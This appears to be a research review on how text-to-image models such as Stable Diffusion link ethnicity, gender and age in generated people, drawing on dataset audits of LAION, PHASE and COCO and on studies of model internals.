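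Some of the failures for ethnicity may be labelling errors. For "a Middle Eastern special ed teacher", the classifier labelled 21% of Stable Diffusion's images as Indian, and human annotators also confuse these two groups. Naik and Nushi found that the automatic labels for black and white people agreed well with human labels, but they had too few images of other groups to check. The gender failures are less likely to be labelling errors, since human and automatic gender labels agreed almost perfectly.

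If a model ignores part of a prompt, any measured effect on other attributes is harder to interpret. Suppose a generator draws women in half of its "male receptionist" images and all of its "female receptionist" images. A researcher who pools equal numbers of each to get a balanced set ends up with 75% women. A weak link between two attributes may then mean only that the model didn't follow the prompt.

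Prompts that did correct an imbalance sometimes caused a new one. When the researchers asked DALL-E 2 for "a portrait of an announcer", it drew mostly men. Asking for a female announcer fixed this, but most of the women looked East Asian, while the male announcers were more racially varied. This is the reverse of the athlete effect, because here a gender word changed the ethnic mix.

The female announcers also looked less like photographs from an image search than the male ones did. Their Fréchet Inception Distance, which is lower when two sets of images are more alike, was 237, compared with 164 for the men. The researchers suggest that the lack of variety among the women may be one of the main causes. They use the announcers as an illustration and don't count the ethnic groups, so the example shows that such a shift can happen but gives little evidence of how common it is.

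### Word order

Whether a model follows an added word can depend on where the word appears in the prompt. In *Can Prompt Modifiers Control Bias?*, Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2024) tested Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 3 and Adobe Firefly with 16 basic prompts and a range of modifiers, placing each modifier before or after the main subject.

Rewording a prompt greatly changed Stable Diffusion's results. All 50 images for "black monk" showed Black people, while all 50 for "monk who is black" showed Asian people, as did all 50 for "monk" alone. "A female Korean soldier" gave 42 women, no men and 8 unclear images, while "A Korean soldier who is female" gave 48 men. Firefly was less sensitive to the wording of the monk prompt, with 34 Black monks out of 52 for "black monk" and 26 for "monk who is black".

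Across all the prompts, the results were closer to the request when the modifier came first. On a scale from 0 to 1, Stable Diffusion's typical deviation from the request was 0.26 with the modifier first and 0.65 with it last. The difference was smallest for DALL-E 3, whose deviations were 0.41 and 0.51. The researchers used that model through ChatGPT, which rewrote their prompts, so the original word order may have mattered less.

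The BiasConnect prompts don't all put the attribute in the same place. The words for gender, age and ethnicity come before the occupation, as in "a photo of a south asian athlete", while most of the words for clothing, emotion and disability come after it, as in "who is happy". Some of the links from clothing, emotion and disability to other attributes may look weak because words near the end of the prompt had less effect on the image.

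Shin and colleagues mostly recorded whether the requested attribute appeared, not what happened to the others, so their study offers only limited help with this section's main question. One exception is that "Asian" produced mainly East Asian people, though Firefly produced a wider range. A broad ethnic word can therefore produce mainly one part of the group it names, and the gender mix in the images will then be the mix for that part.

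### Links among the pictures a model already makes

Some studies look for links without naming any demographic group in the prompt. Gisselbaek, Minsart and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the stereotypes*, generated 1,200 faces of anesthesiologists, half with DALL-E 2 and half with Midjourney 5.1. Their prompts named six jobs, including cardiac anesthesiologist, obstetric anesthesiologist and head of department. Three reviewers judged the gender, ethnicity and age of each face. Most of the ethnic groups were too small to analyse separately, so the researchers compared White faces with all the others.

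| | Men among White figures | Men among non-White figures |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 78.1% | 61.9% |
| Midjourney | 77.2% | 89% |

The two systems had opposite patterns for the same prompts in the same month, so no single rule linked ethnicity to gender. These figures show an association within the models' outputs, not the effect of typing "a Black anesthesiologist". Naming a group in the prompt can give a different gender mix from selecting that group among existing pictures.

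Another problem is that the percentages combine all six jobs. In DALL-E 2's images, 96% of the heads of department were White, compared with 43.8% of the obstetric anesthesiologists. The reviewers scored the heads of department as highly masculine and the obstetric anesthesiologists as highly feminine. Combining these jobs makes White figures more likely to be male than the others, even if gender and ethnicity are independent within each job.

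The mix of jobs could also explain Midjourney's opposite pattern. Of its obstetric anesthesiologists, 91.6% were White, compared with only 68.3% of its regional anesthesiologists, whom the reviewers rated as masculine. Combining these two groups makes White figures more female. Both differences are so large that chance is an unlikely explanation, but the mix of jobs could account for some or all of them. Separate tables for each job would show whether it does.

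The findings on age are stronger in this respect because Gisselbaek and colleagues analysed each job separately. Older faces were more often male in every job except cardiac anesthesiologist. They were also more often White among general, cardiac and obstetric anesthesiologists.

The reviewers' agreement on ethnicity varied widely, with kappas from 0.13 for DALL-E 2's heads of department to 0.87 for Midjourney's obstetric anesthesiologists. The lowest figure is weaker evidence of disagreement than it seems, because kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance. When nearly everyone in a set is White, two reviewers will agree most of the time by chance, so a few disagreements are enough to pull kappa close to zero.

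### When everyone in a group looks alike

Naming a group can also make its members look more alike. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* reports that Stable Diffusion XL showed nearly all Middle Eastern men with beards, brown skin and traditional clothes. A user would probably have to ask for a suit to get a Middle Eastern man in one, but might get a white man in a suit without asking.

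Ghosh and Caliskan found a similar pattern when they compared images generated from the same prompt. The similarity scores had variances of 0.10 to 0.12 for people from the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, but below 0.01 for people from Papua New Guinea, Egypt, Bangladesh and Ethiopia. Ghosh and Caliskan take this as a sign that the model represents people from the latter four countries more narrowly, and suggest that its training data contained fewer varied examples of them.

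The researchers' clearest evidence that naming a place changes more than ethnicity is the sexualisation of women. They ran the images through a detector that estimates how sexually suggestive a picture is. The average score was 0.26 for "woman" with no place named, 0.77 for women from Venezuela, 0.73 for women from Colombia and 0.13 for women from Japan. The Latin American scores would have been higher if Stable Diffusion's safety filter had not replaced some of the most explicit images with black squares. The detector may be biased, but the researchers also checked the images by eye and saw the same pattern.

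Prompts for men gave averages of around 0.04. The effect of naming Venezuela or Colombia therefore depended on gender, and a study of nationality alone or gender alone would have missed much of it. Counting men and women is also an incomplete measure, because a model could draw equal numbers of Venezuelan men and women and still depict them very differently.

Words for personal qualities can have similar effects. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* reports that Stable Diffusion XL drew mostly women when asked for beautiful people and mostly men when asked for intelligent people. None of the model's images of terrorists showed a white person. The study used 10,000 images for each word, so sampling error is negligible.

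### What the 2026 audits tested

All the results so far come from models released before 2025. More recent audits provide little evidence on whether naming an ethnicity still changes the gender mix. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 images of people in 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion, from 1.5 to 3 Medium, and 100 images with OpenAI's GPT-image-1. They used only neutral prompts that named no ethnicity, such as "a headshot of a judge", so the audit cannot show how naming one affects the gender mix.

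It also covers mostly old models. GPT-image-1 is the only one from 2025 or later, and it has only 20 images for each of five occupations, so a share near 50% is uncertain by about 22 points. Gupta and Brown describe this part of their work as preliminary. Their Stable Diffusion results use 100 images per occupation, which reduces the uncertainty to about 10 points.

The 2026 audit by Wei and colleagues also used a neutral prompt, and *BAFIS* changed the language of the prompt, which is a different edit from adding an attribute. None of these results shows how adding "South Asian" to a prompt affects the gender of the people a current model depicts.

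The older findings can't fill the gap on their own, because the models' gender mix has not moved steadily in one direction. Gupta and Brown found that men made up 77.0% of the people in Stable Diffusion 1.5's images, 77.3% in version 2.1, 81.0% in Stable Diffusion XL and 70.1% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Between Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the share of men among teachers fell from about three quarters or more to 45%, while the share among pilots rose to 98%, from between 80% and 88% in the earlier versions. If the overall gender mix of a job can change this much between versions, the gender mix within one ethnic group could change as well.

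The wording of neutral prompts may also affect the share of men in the images, though the audit's evidence for this is weaker than it seems. For each occupation, Gupta and Brown compared the share of men across five phrasings and found an average standard deviation of 9.6 percentage points for the oldest model and 13.3 for the newest. But with only 20 images per phrasing and shares between 50% and 80%, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 9 to 11 points, so much of the variation may be due to chance.

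Their data also show why a test of ethnicity needs prompts that name it. They labelled the race and gender of every figure, and the classifier labelled only 0.7% of the people as Indian. That is about 56 of 8,000 images, or fewer than three per occupation across all four models, which is too few to estimate the share of women among Indian engineers.

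## Gaps in the training data where attributes combine

Intersectional data sparsity is a shortage of training examples for particular combinations of attributes. A collection can hold millions of photographs of people and still have few of a given combination. Two genders, seven ethnic groups and five age bands make 70 combinations, and adding the 26 occupations in the BiasConnect experiments would make 1,820.

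A set of labels called PHASE shows how quickly the numbers fall when attributes combine. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* describes how crowd workers judged the gender, ethnicity and age of 35,347 people in images from Conceptual Captions, a Google collection of 3.3 million captioned web pictures. Three workers judged each person, and the majority view became the label.

The workers labelled 22,098 people as White, 980 as Indian (the dataset's term for South Asian), 373 as Middle Eastern and 211 as Southeast Asian. Only 1,375 people looked 65 or older. If gender, ethnicity and age were independent, these totals would give about 6,400 White men aged 30 to 64 and three Southeast Asian women aged 65 or older. About half of the 70 groups would have fewer than 50 people, and 17 would have fewer than ten, whereas equal groups would have about 505 each.

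Disagreement between the workers makes some groups look smaller than they are. The workers chose "Middle Eastern" 5,513 times, enough to give more than 1,800 people three votes each, but a majority chose it for only 373 people.

Adding an activity reduces the numbers further. In PHASE, 26.9% of the men are doing sports, compared with 5.1% of the women, or about 630 women. If Indian people were as common among these women as among everyone else, the dataset would include about 18 Indian sportswomen. Girrbach and colleagues labelled almost 200 million people in LAION-400M, where the same proportions would give about 100,000 Indian sportswomen. They would still make up the same share of the collection.

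### Rare parts and rare combinations

As in the pictures from FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Black women could be rare in a collection because it has few women and few Black people, or rarer than those two shares predict. A ratio separates the two cases:

ratio = P(Black woman) / [P(Black) · P(woman)].

Rearranging this gives

P(woman | Black) = ratio · P(woman).

If the ratio is 1, women make up the same share of Black people as of everyone in the data, however few Black women there are. If it is 0.5, women's share among Black people is half their share overall. Only a ratio other than 1 directly skews the gender mix within a group, although having few examples may cause other problems in training.

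In the PHASE dataset, 63.6% of the people are men and 62.5% are White. If gender and race were independent, it would include about 14,060 White men. It includes 13,651, or 3% fewer. The gap is larger for Black women. Women are 35.1% of everyone in the dataset, so independence would mean about 1,286 women among its 3,664 Black people. There are 823, or 36% fewer, which makes women only 22.5% of the Black people in the dataset.

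Even so, Black women are scarce mostly because the overall shares of women and of Black people are low. Dividing everyone equally among the 14 combinations of gender and ethnicity would give about 2,500 Black women. The low overall shares reduce this to 1,286, but the actual count is 823, which is 463 fewer. Only this further shortfall makes the gender mix among Black people differ from the mix in the data as a whole. It is too large to be chance, even allowing for photographs that show several people from the same team or band.

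Sport may explain part of the gap. Women are about 9% of the people doing sports in PHASE and 41% of everyone else. If Black people appear in sports photographs more often than others do, that alone would lower the share of women among Black people in the dataset. But sport would explain the whole gap only if nearly 60% of the Black people were doing sports, compared with 19% of everyone in the dataset. That seems too high, so sport is probably not the only cause.

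The cause of the gender gap matters for a prompt such as "a photo of a Black athlete", which already specifies sport. If the Black people in a collection were more often male only because they appeared in more sports photographs, Black athletes would be male no more often than other athletes. A gap across a whole collection is therefore only weak evidence about the gender mix within a particular occupation.

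COCO, an older image collection captioned by paid annotators, shows a similar pattern for skin colour. In *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) used crowd workers' labels for 15,762 COCO images. Women were the main subject in 20.6% of the images of darker-skinned people and 25.7% of those of lighter-skinned people, while men were the main subject in 65.1% and 52.8% respectively. Only 226 images showed darker-skinned women.

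Among the images with a clear skin-colour label, women are the subject of 25.2%, so there would be 278 images of darker-skinned women if gender and skin colour were independent. The actual count is 226, a ratio of 0.81. There seems to be almost no gap if all the images are used instead, because women are the subject of 21.0% of them, which gives an expected count of 232. This comparison is less fair because the full set includes many images in which the workers could not determine skin colour, and gender is probably harder to see in these too. The problem hardly affects PHASE, where only about 1% of the people have no gender label.

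### What the LAION collections contain

Stable Diffusion was trained on the much larger LAION collections. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, sampled about a million image addresses from the largest of these, downloaded the 464,161 images still available, and found 79,902 usable faces. They labelled every face with two classifiers, FairFace and DeepFace, to check whether the results depended on which one they used.

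Their measure, Ducher's Z, is 0 when two attributes are independent. For a small group that is rarer than expected, it equals the ratio above minus 1. With FairFace's labels, the score for Middle Eastern women was −0.32 (95% confidence interval −0.34 to −0.30), so they were about a third rarer than they would be if gender and ethnicity were independent. FairFace labelled roughly 41% of all faces as female, so the score implies that women were about 28% of the Middle Eastern faces. With DeepFace's labels, Middle Eastern women were also rarer than expected.

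This was the only ethnic group in which both classifiers found a shortage of women. For Black women, whose PHASE score would be −0.36, DeepFace found a shortage and FairFace a slight excess. DeepFace labelled more than 70% of all faces as male, compared with 57% to 61% for FairFace. If DeepFace mistakes women for men, and does so more often with Black women, it would report a shortage that isn't there. The audit also used only faces, so it may have missed people in action photographs whose faces were small or hidden. The human labels in PHASE are probably more reliable than either classifier, but they describe a different collection.

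Shukla and colleagues' images of South Asian athletes showed mostly men, although there is no agreement that LAION has a shortage of Indian women. If a gap in LAION explains this result, it may exist only among athletes. The audit could not have detected such a gap because it did not divide faces by occupation or activity.

Gender was more strongly and consistently linked with age than with ethnicity. FairFace detected more women than expected below 30 and more men above, and DeepFace showed the same pattern with the division at 40. Women in their twenties scored +0.35, which is 35% of the way from independence to the strongest link possible given the total numbers of women and of people in their twenties. A word such as "elderly" should therefore make men more common in the images from a model that copies this data, which fits the mostly male older anesthesiologists in Gisselbaek and colleagues'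 images. FairFace also detected few people over 60 in most ethnic groups and few young children in most non-White groups, so naming an ethnicity could change the age range too.

Girrbach and colleagues labelled people in the smaller LAION-400M dataset, using the 90.7% of its images they could recover. They used a detector to find the people and discarded anyone who appeared too small to judge, which left 199.9 million people in 107.5 million images. Their classifiers labelled 42% of these people as men and 35% as women, with the rest unclear or in a mixed group. About 28% were labelled White, four times the share of the next largest group, Black people. More than half had no clear ethnicity label, so White people were a majority of those with one. The true share of White people is probably higher, because the classifier labelled them "unclear" more often than others.

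Only 17% of the images show both men and women. Since a caption describes a whole image, a model can often associate the caption's words with one gender.

The paper doesn't report gender shares within each ethnic group, although they could be calculated from the labels, which the researchers share on request. The researchers instead looked for topics associated with each of 14 combinations of gender and ethnicity. An AI model described every person, and sparse autoencoders, another type of neural network, found recurring themes in the descriptions. The researchers then calculated the pointwise mutual information of each group and topic, which is the logarithm of the same kind of ratio as the one for Black women. Zero again means independence. The table lists some of the topics with the strongest associations.

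| Perceived ethnicity | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black | basketball, American football, assault | gymnastics, poverty, skin conditions |
| East Asian | comics, video games, martial arts | comics, Chinese medicine, school |
| Latino | bullfighting, soccer, luxury cars | off-road motorcycling, nutrition, women's rights |
| Middle Eastern | Islam, weapons, military service | Islam, archaeology, data protection |
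| South Asian | kabaddi, cricket, Bollywood | Hinduism, kabaddi, traditional music |
| Southeast Asian | Buddhism, martial arts, manual work | markets, fruit and vegetables, natural medicine |
| White | men's health, ice hockey, ageing | beauty pageants, pregnancy, flowers |

The researchers could not explain why "volcanic eruption" scored highly for Black women. "Curling" also scored highly for them, possibly because the descriptions mentioned curly hair. The topics for White people are general ones, such as ageing and pregnancy, while those for other groups are more often regional or ethnic. Girrbach and colleagues see the general topics as a sign that White people are the default in the collection.

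The sports are more informative. Cricket scored 1.90 for South Asian men but was not among the top 20 topics for South Asian women. Kabaddi, a South Asian contact sport, scored about 2.1 for both. These scores are consistent with a collection in which most South Asian athletes are men, but they don't measure the number of athletes, because a topic can score highly for being distinctive of a group even if few people in the group appear with it.

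News photographs of wars and crimes could be one reason for the shortage of women among the Middle Eastern people in the collection, much as sports photographs might be for Black people in PHASE. Weapons and military service are prominent topics for Middle Eastern men. People who look Middle Eastern appear with crime-related captions about three times as often as expected from their overall share, and men in general are over-represented in images with such captions by 57%.

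### How well the data predict a model's gender bias

A gap in the data affects generated images only if models reproduce it. Girrbach and colleagues tested this for gender with about 2,600 words, mostly social roles such as "sailor" or "client", that each appeared at least 100 times in the captions. For each word, they took the captioned images that showed only men or only women and calculated the share showing women. They then gave two early versions of Stable Diffusion prompts such as "a picture of a sailor", collected up to 100 clear images of one person per word, and calculated the share of women again.

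A straight line relating the two shares accounted for 64% of the variation between words in Stable Diffusion 1.1 (R² = 0.64) and 63% in version 1.4 (R² = 0.63). The researchers also measured whether each word was closer to pictures of women or of men in CLIP, which supplies Stable Diffusion's text encoder. For this measure, the line accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation between words, depending on which pictures they used.

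The researchers summarise this as predicting 60–70% of the models' gender bias. That figure is R², which measures how well the line fits, not how large the bias is. The line could fit perfectly even if a model doubled every word's distance from an even split, so the figure does not mean that the data caused 60–70% of the bias and the model added the rest. Girrbach and colleagues did find signs that the models exaggerate bias in the data. Many words that accompanied mostly women in the data still produced mostly men, and the extremes seemed to become more extreme. But fitting a curve instead of a straight line raised R² by only one to three percentage points.

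The true connection may be closer than these figures suggest, because the researchers counted all captions containing a word, including those that also stated a gender. In Seshadri and colleagues' occupational sample, 59.5% of the captions stated a gender, and excluding them brought the data closer to the model's output.

The same test for ethnicity was inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with non-White people. Suppose a word appears in 100 captions, the minimum for the gender test, and each image shows one person. At the collection's overall rates, about 77 of those people would have a gender label, but only about seven would be Black, and perhaps three of those seven would be women. Finding 100 Black people would take more than 1,400 captions, and all the other non-White groups are smaller.

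There is good evidence that models pick up gender associations from their training data for single words such as "sailor". The claim that a shortage of South Asian sportswomen in the data causes a model to draw South Asian athletes as men extends that result by analogy. The analogy is reasonable, but nobody has tested it at this scale.

### Which pictures have an ethnic word in the caption

What a model learns from the phrase "South Asian" also depends on which pictures have it in their captions, and captions seem to name ethnicity rarely and unevenly. Zhao and colleagues estimated that annotators in COCO used a racial term for 0.54% of the people who looked Black and 0.03% of those who looked White. Of the captions that described someone as white, 26.9% also mentioned a person of another race.

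This pattern also appears in Dutch and German. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) found that annotators in both languages often mentioned the ethnicity of non-white people, but mentioned that of white people almost only when someone of another ethnicity was in the same picture. One explanation it offers is that paid annotators feel pressure to find something worth mentioning, since a very general description might be rejected.

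People who write alt text have different reasons for writing, so these rates may not apply to LAION. They often identify people by name or country. Seshadri and colleagues quote the caption "BCCI president N Srinivasan", which refers to the head of India's cricket board and contains no ethnic term. Girrbach and colleagues found "India" or "Indian" in the captions of 601,939 images with people, almost as many as for the United States, which ranked first with 603,457. A model therefore has many examples of people with the word "Indian". The broader term "South Asian" may be much rarer and could accompany different pictures.

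There is some evidence that ethnic terms in alt text often don't match the appearance of the people pictured. To train their classifier, Girrbach and colleagues selected a million people for each group from images whose captions contained a related term or country name. Three AI models then classified each person by appearance. All three matched the caption's group for 33.5% of the people selected with terms for Black people, but for only 2.7% of those selected with terms for Latinos. Some mismatches come from unclear pictures or from words with several meanings, such as "black". But a caption containing "Mexico" can also describe a tourist there or a visiting football team, and an image model would learn from those pictures too.

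CLIP shows traces of the same pattern. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) compared how well face images matched "a photo of a person" and a phrase that also named the person's race. The neutral phrase was the better match for 33% to 54% of the white faces, depending on the dataset. For Black and Asian faces, the phrase that named the race was more consistently the better match. This is probably because web captions don't mention that a person is white, though the test did not examine CLIP's training captions.

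Replacing human captions with machine-written ones may not solve the problem. *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that AI-written texts about pictures of Black people often included "Black" or "African-American", while those about white people did not include "white" or "Caucasian". The comparison used only ten scenes, but the same omission could occur when developers use such models to rewrite training captions.

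All these measurements compare ethnic groups with each other. They do not show whether captions name ethnicity at different rates for men and women in the same group, which would change the gender mix of images captioned with an ethnic word.

Captions may mention ethnicity more often for some people than for others, as they do with gender. Across the occupations that Seshadri and colleagues studied, captions were less likely to specify that someone was a woman where women were more common (correlation −0.46). If people mention ethnicity when it seems unusual for a job, how often they do so could depend on the combination of ethnicity, gender and occupation. Captions might then use "South Asian" more often for a South Asian female boxer than for a South Asian male cricketer. In that case, images captioned "South Asian" would include a higher share of women than the group as a whole, the opposite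 of the shift that Shukla and colleagues found for athletes.

### Stereotypes that link ethnicity and gender

Photographs on the web reflect partly who does what in the world and partly what photographers and editors choose to show. Psychologists have studied one possible influence on those choices, a set of stereotypes in which Asian people seem more feminine and Black people more masculine. Bao and Gries review this research in *Intersectional Race-Gender Stereotypes in Natural Language*. In several experiments, people recognised or categorised the faces of Asian women and Black men more quickly and accurately than those of Asian men and Black women. Children show a similar pattern from about the age of five.

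Two of the findings they review are more directly relevant to photographs. A 2017 study by Schug and colleagues found that popular magazines under-represented Asian men and Black women. Galinsky and colleagues found in 2013 that Black athletes were better represented in sports that people regard as more masculine. If that pattern holds, even a fair sample of sports photographs would link ethnicity and gender.

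Bao and Gries then tested whether the same stereotypes appear in written English. They gave 12 language models sentences with a blank, such as "Most ___ men are masculine", and compared the probabilities of "Asian" and "Black" as the missing word. The models associated Asian men with masculinity less strongly than they did Black men, by 0.46 standard deviations. For women, the difference was zero.

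They use this result to dispute the description of racial stereotypes as "gendered". The models associated Asian men and women with being less athletic and less assertive than their Black counterparts, but also friendlier and more capable. Friendliness could be part of a feminine stereotype, but capability fits less easily. Bao and Gries conclude that a single scale from masculine to feminine is too simple, and that warmth and competence need separate measures. Defenders of the gendered account can reply that it explains much of the pattern with one idea. Neither account alone predicts the gender mix in a collection of photographs, because people can regard a group of men as unmasculine and still photograph them often.

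The categories matter more for image generators. Goh and Trofimchuk found in 2022 that people saw East Asian men as less masculine than South Asian, White or Black men, so a stereotype about "Asians" may not apply to South Asians. If it did, it would predict more women among South Asian athletes, not fewer. The shortage of Black women in magazines matches the one in PHASE, but LAION showed no such shortage when classified with FairFace. This research mostly compares Asian and Black people, so it does little to explain the shortage of Middle Eastern women, the only shortage that appeared in LAION with both classifiers.

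## How a model turns thin data into linked attributes

A trained image model generates pictures using numerical weights learned from its training images, without consulting the images themselves. A link between ethnicity and gender in the training data can therefore affect a picture only through how those weights process the prompt. Several steps lead from the words "South Asian" to a picture of a man. Researchers have tested some of these steps, mostly with gender words or objects, while others are inferences.

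### From a word to every part of the image

The text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a list of numbers. In CLIP's text encoder, which most versions of Stable Diffusion use, these numbers depend on the token itself and everything before it. Adding "South Asian" to "a photo of an athlete" therefore changes the numbers for "athlete" and for the filler tokens that pad the prompt to a fixed length. Ni, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *RADIANCE* that newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux also use a larger language model, T5. In T5, a token's numbers can depend on the whole prompt.

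So the generative backbone receives a representation of "athlete" that the ethnicity term has changed, rather than the original representation plus a separate ethnicity setting. The changed representation may include anything the encoder has learned about South Asian athletes, such as their usual gender.

This may also explain the effect of word order in Shin and colleagues' tests, where "black monk" produced images of only Black people and "monk who is black" produced images of only Asian people. In the second phrase, "monk" comes before "black", so CLIP's numbers for "monk" cannot reflect the word "black". This explanation is an inference, because Shin and colleagues did not look inside the model.

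The mechanism that carries the prompt into the image is called cross-attention:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

For each patch of the unfinished image, the network calculates a query, a list of *d* numbers based on what the patch currently contains. For each token in the prompt, it calculates a key and a value. Q, K and V are tables of all the queries, keys and values. Multiplying Q by the transpose of K gives a score for each patch-token pair, and dividing by √d stops the scores from growing with *d*. The softmax function turns each patch's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Multiplying these weights by V gives each patch a weighted average of the tokens' values. The network does this in many layers and at every step of noise removal.

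Suppose a patch where a shirt will appear puts a weight of 0.6 on "athlete", 0.3 on "South Asian" and 0.1 on everything else. "South Asian" affects the shirt directly through the 0.3 and indirectly through the 0.6, because the encoder has already mixed "South Asian" into "athlete". Nothing in the formula limits an ethnic term's effect to skin or facial features.

Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023) tested how changing a single word in a prompt affects the rest of the image in *Stable Diffusion Exposed*. They took captions containing "person", replaced it with "man" or "woman", and generated images for all three versions from the same starting noise. Objects named in the prompt appeared at similar rates in all three, but unnamed objects appeared at different rates depending on the gender word. A demographic word can therefore change parts of the image unrelated to the body. The experiment did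 not include ethnic words.

### Neutral prompts lie closer to masculine ones

Wu and colleagues also measured how similar the neutral version was to each of the others, both as an encoded prompt and after the last step of noise removal. A score of 1 means the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. These results come from 418 captions, with five images per prompt.

| Stable Diffusion version | Encoded prompt: "person" and "man" | Encoded prompt: "person" and "woman" | After noise removal: "person" and "man" | After noise removal: "person" and "woman" |
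|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.931 | 0.909 | 0.798 | 0.770 |
| 2.0 | 0.982 | 0.980 | 0.790 | 0.767 |
| 2.1 | 0.982 | 0.980 | 0.782 | 0.755 |

"Person" was closer to "man" than to "woman" in every comparison. In the encoded prompts, the difference was 0.022 in version 1.4 and 0.002 in the later versions, yet the difference after noise removal hardly changed. The backbone may add its own bias. The scores may also not be comparable across versions, because version 2 uses a different text encoder that rates all three prompts as very similar. Measured as distance from a perfect score of 1, "man" was 24% closer than "woman" in version 1.4 and about 10% closer in version 2.0, a much smaller drop than the raw difference shows.

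*SCALEX* (Zeng, Chen and Wong, 2025) examines the middle layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5. For chefs, construction workers and police officers, the neutral prompt was closer to the male version than to the female one, while teachers were more balanced. Closeness alone does not prove that the pictures show men, but the professions closest to the male version also produced the fewest images of women.

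Zeng and colleagues repeated the test with other ways of indicating gender. Results for first names such as Sarah and John had a correlation of 0.85 with the main results, which used "female" and "male", and results for "she" and "he" had a correlation of 0.84. The researchers suggest that names match the main results less well because names are also associated with age and region. This is plausible, and would be another case of one word bringing several attributes with it, but the figures barely support it, since names matched about as well as pronouns.

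Neither study compared "a South Asian athlete" with its male and female versions, though this would be easy to do. If the effect Shukla and colleagues found arises inside the text encoder or the middle layer, the South Asian prompt should lean further towards its male version than the neutral prompt does.

### Features that serve two attributes

Attribute entanglement is a link inside a model that causes a change in one attribute to change another, though the user did not ask for the second change. It can arise when an internal feature affects both attributes. In *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for such features in Stable Diffusion and in a smaller model trained only on celebrity faces.

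They used a sparse autoencoder to separate a middle layer's activity into many distinct features. They then calculated which features most influenced whether a classifier would output, for example, "man" or "woman", and inspected how those features affected images.

Several features could affect one attribute. Short hair and moustaches, for example, both influenced perceived gender. One feature could also affect several attributes, as a feature for side-on poses influenced both gender and age. Shi and colleagues suggest this is because side poses often appear in pictures of older men. If so, a request for an older person could strengthen the side-pose feature and make the person more likely to look male.

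This is direct evidence that two attributes can share a feature, though the researchers named the features by eye and did not count side poses in the training data. They give no example linking ethnicity with gender, and they say some racial features are still hard to identify precisely.

### Why few examples produce a default instead of variety

A small number of examples can still produce a varied range of people. If a collection held only 50 pictures of South Asian sportswomen, all different, a model that reproduced its data perfectly would rarely draw such women, but when it did, they would vary as much as the women in the pictures.

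Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average error over all the pictures. If one picture in 10,000 shows a South Asian sportswoman, the model could draw her badly every time with almost no effect on that average. Changes that help with common pictures nearly always reduce the average error more than changes that help with rare ones, so the model tends to reuse what works for common pictures when it draws rare ones.

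Rodriguez, Stromberg and colleagues (2025) found signs of this reuse in *CORAL*, a study of diffusion models trained on unbalanced classes of images. In the middle layer, the representations of rare classes overlapped heavily with those of common ones, and the researchers call the result "feature borrowing". The images of rare classes were less varied and of lower quality, and a training method that separated the classes' representations improved both.

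*Imbalance in Balance* (2025) illustrates the same problem with points on a plane instead of pictures. The researchers trained a small diffusion model on two clusters of points. When the clusters were the same size, the model placed new points correctly. When one cluster had 99 times as many points as the other, the model's points for the small cluster shifted towards the large one, even though the researchers had specified which cluster they wanted.

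Whether borrowing adds more men depends on which group the model borrows from. A model that has learned too little about South Asian sportswomen might borrow from South Asian sportsmen, which would make its South Asian athletes more often male. Or it might borrow from athletes of other ethnicities, which would move the gender mix closer to that of athletes in general. Shukla and colleagues' result fits the first possibility better, but none of these experiments shows which one occurs in a text-to-image model. The near-identical Middle Eastern men in Stable Diffusion XL's images may be a default produced by the first kind of borrowing.

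### Rare concepts and unequal data

Image models can struggle to generate rare concepts even when the training data contains thousands of examples. In *Generating images of rare concepts using pre-trained diffusion models*, Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion to make 100 images for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They ranked the classes by how often they appeared in the captions of LAION-2B, the English-language part of the data. A classifier identified the intended class in only about 50% of the images from the rarest quarter of classes, although many of these classes had appeared thousands of times. Some of the failures were probably the classifier's own mistakes, since it correctly identified only 88.2% of real test photographs.

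Samuel and colleagues suggest that whether a model can draw a rare class depends on the static it starts from. A common class such as "dog" appears in training with so many samples of static that the model can get from almost any static to a dog. For a rare class, only some samples lead to the right picture. To test this, they searched for suitable static using a few reference photographs, and the images became more accurate without any change to the model. This suggests that the model had retained some information about the rare classes, but it isn't conclusive, because the search could have put information from the photographs into the static.

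If the same thing happens with people, most samples of static might produce a man for the prompt "a South Asian athlete", and only a few a woman. Nobody seems to have tested this. A shortage of images may not be the main problem. Samuel and colleagues found failures mostly in classes with fewer than 10,000 examples, whereas LAION-400M may contain about 100,000 images of Indian sportswomen. The number with a suitable caption is unknown and could be far smaller.

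*Imbalance in Balance* tested whether it is the total number of examples that matters or the ratio between concepts. The researchers chose two pairs of concepts that never appeared together in their data, a piano with a submarine and a volcano with twins. They further trained a model on separate pictures of each concept, then asked it for both in one image. A vision-language model checked whether both were present and correctly related.

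| Pair | Pictures of the commoner concept | Pictures of the rarer concept | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piano and submarine | 3,000 | 30 | 16% |
| Piano and submarine | 15,000 | 150 | 20% |
| Piano and submarine | 150 | 150 | 56% |
| Volcano and twins | 1,000 | 100 | 28% |
| Volcano and twins | 5,000 | 500 | 20% |
| Volcano and twins | 500 | 500 | 64% |

Using five times as much data made no clear difference to the success rate. Removing most pictures of the more common concept, while keeping every picture of the rarer one, roughly tripled it. The gains from removing pictures were 36 and 44 points, with margins of error of about 25 points if each caption produced one image, so they are unlikely to be chance. But each success rate comes from only 25 captions, so the test could easily have missed a moderate benefit from more data.

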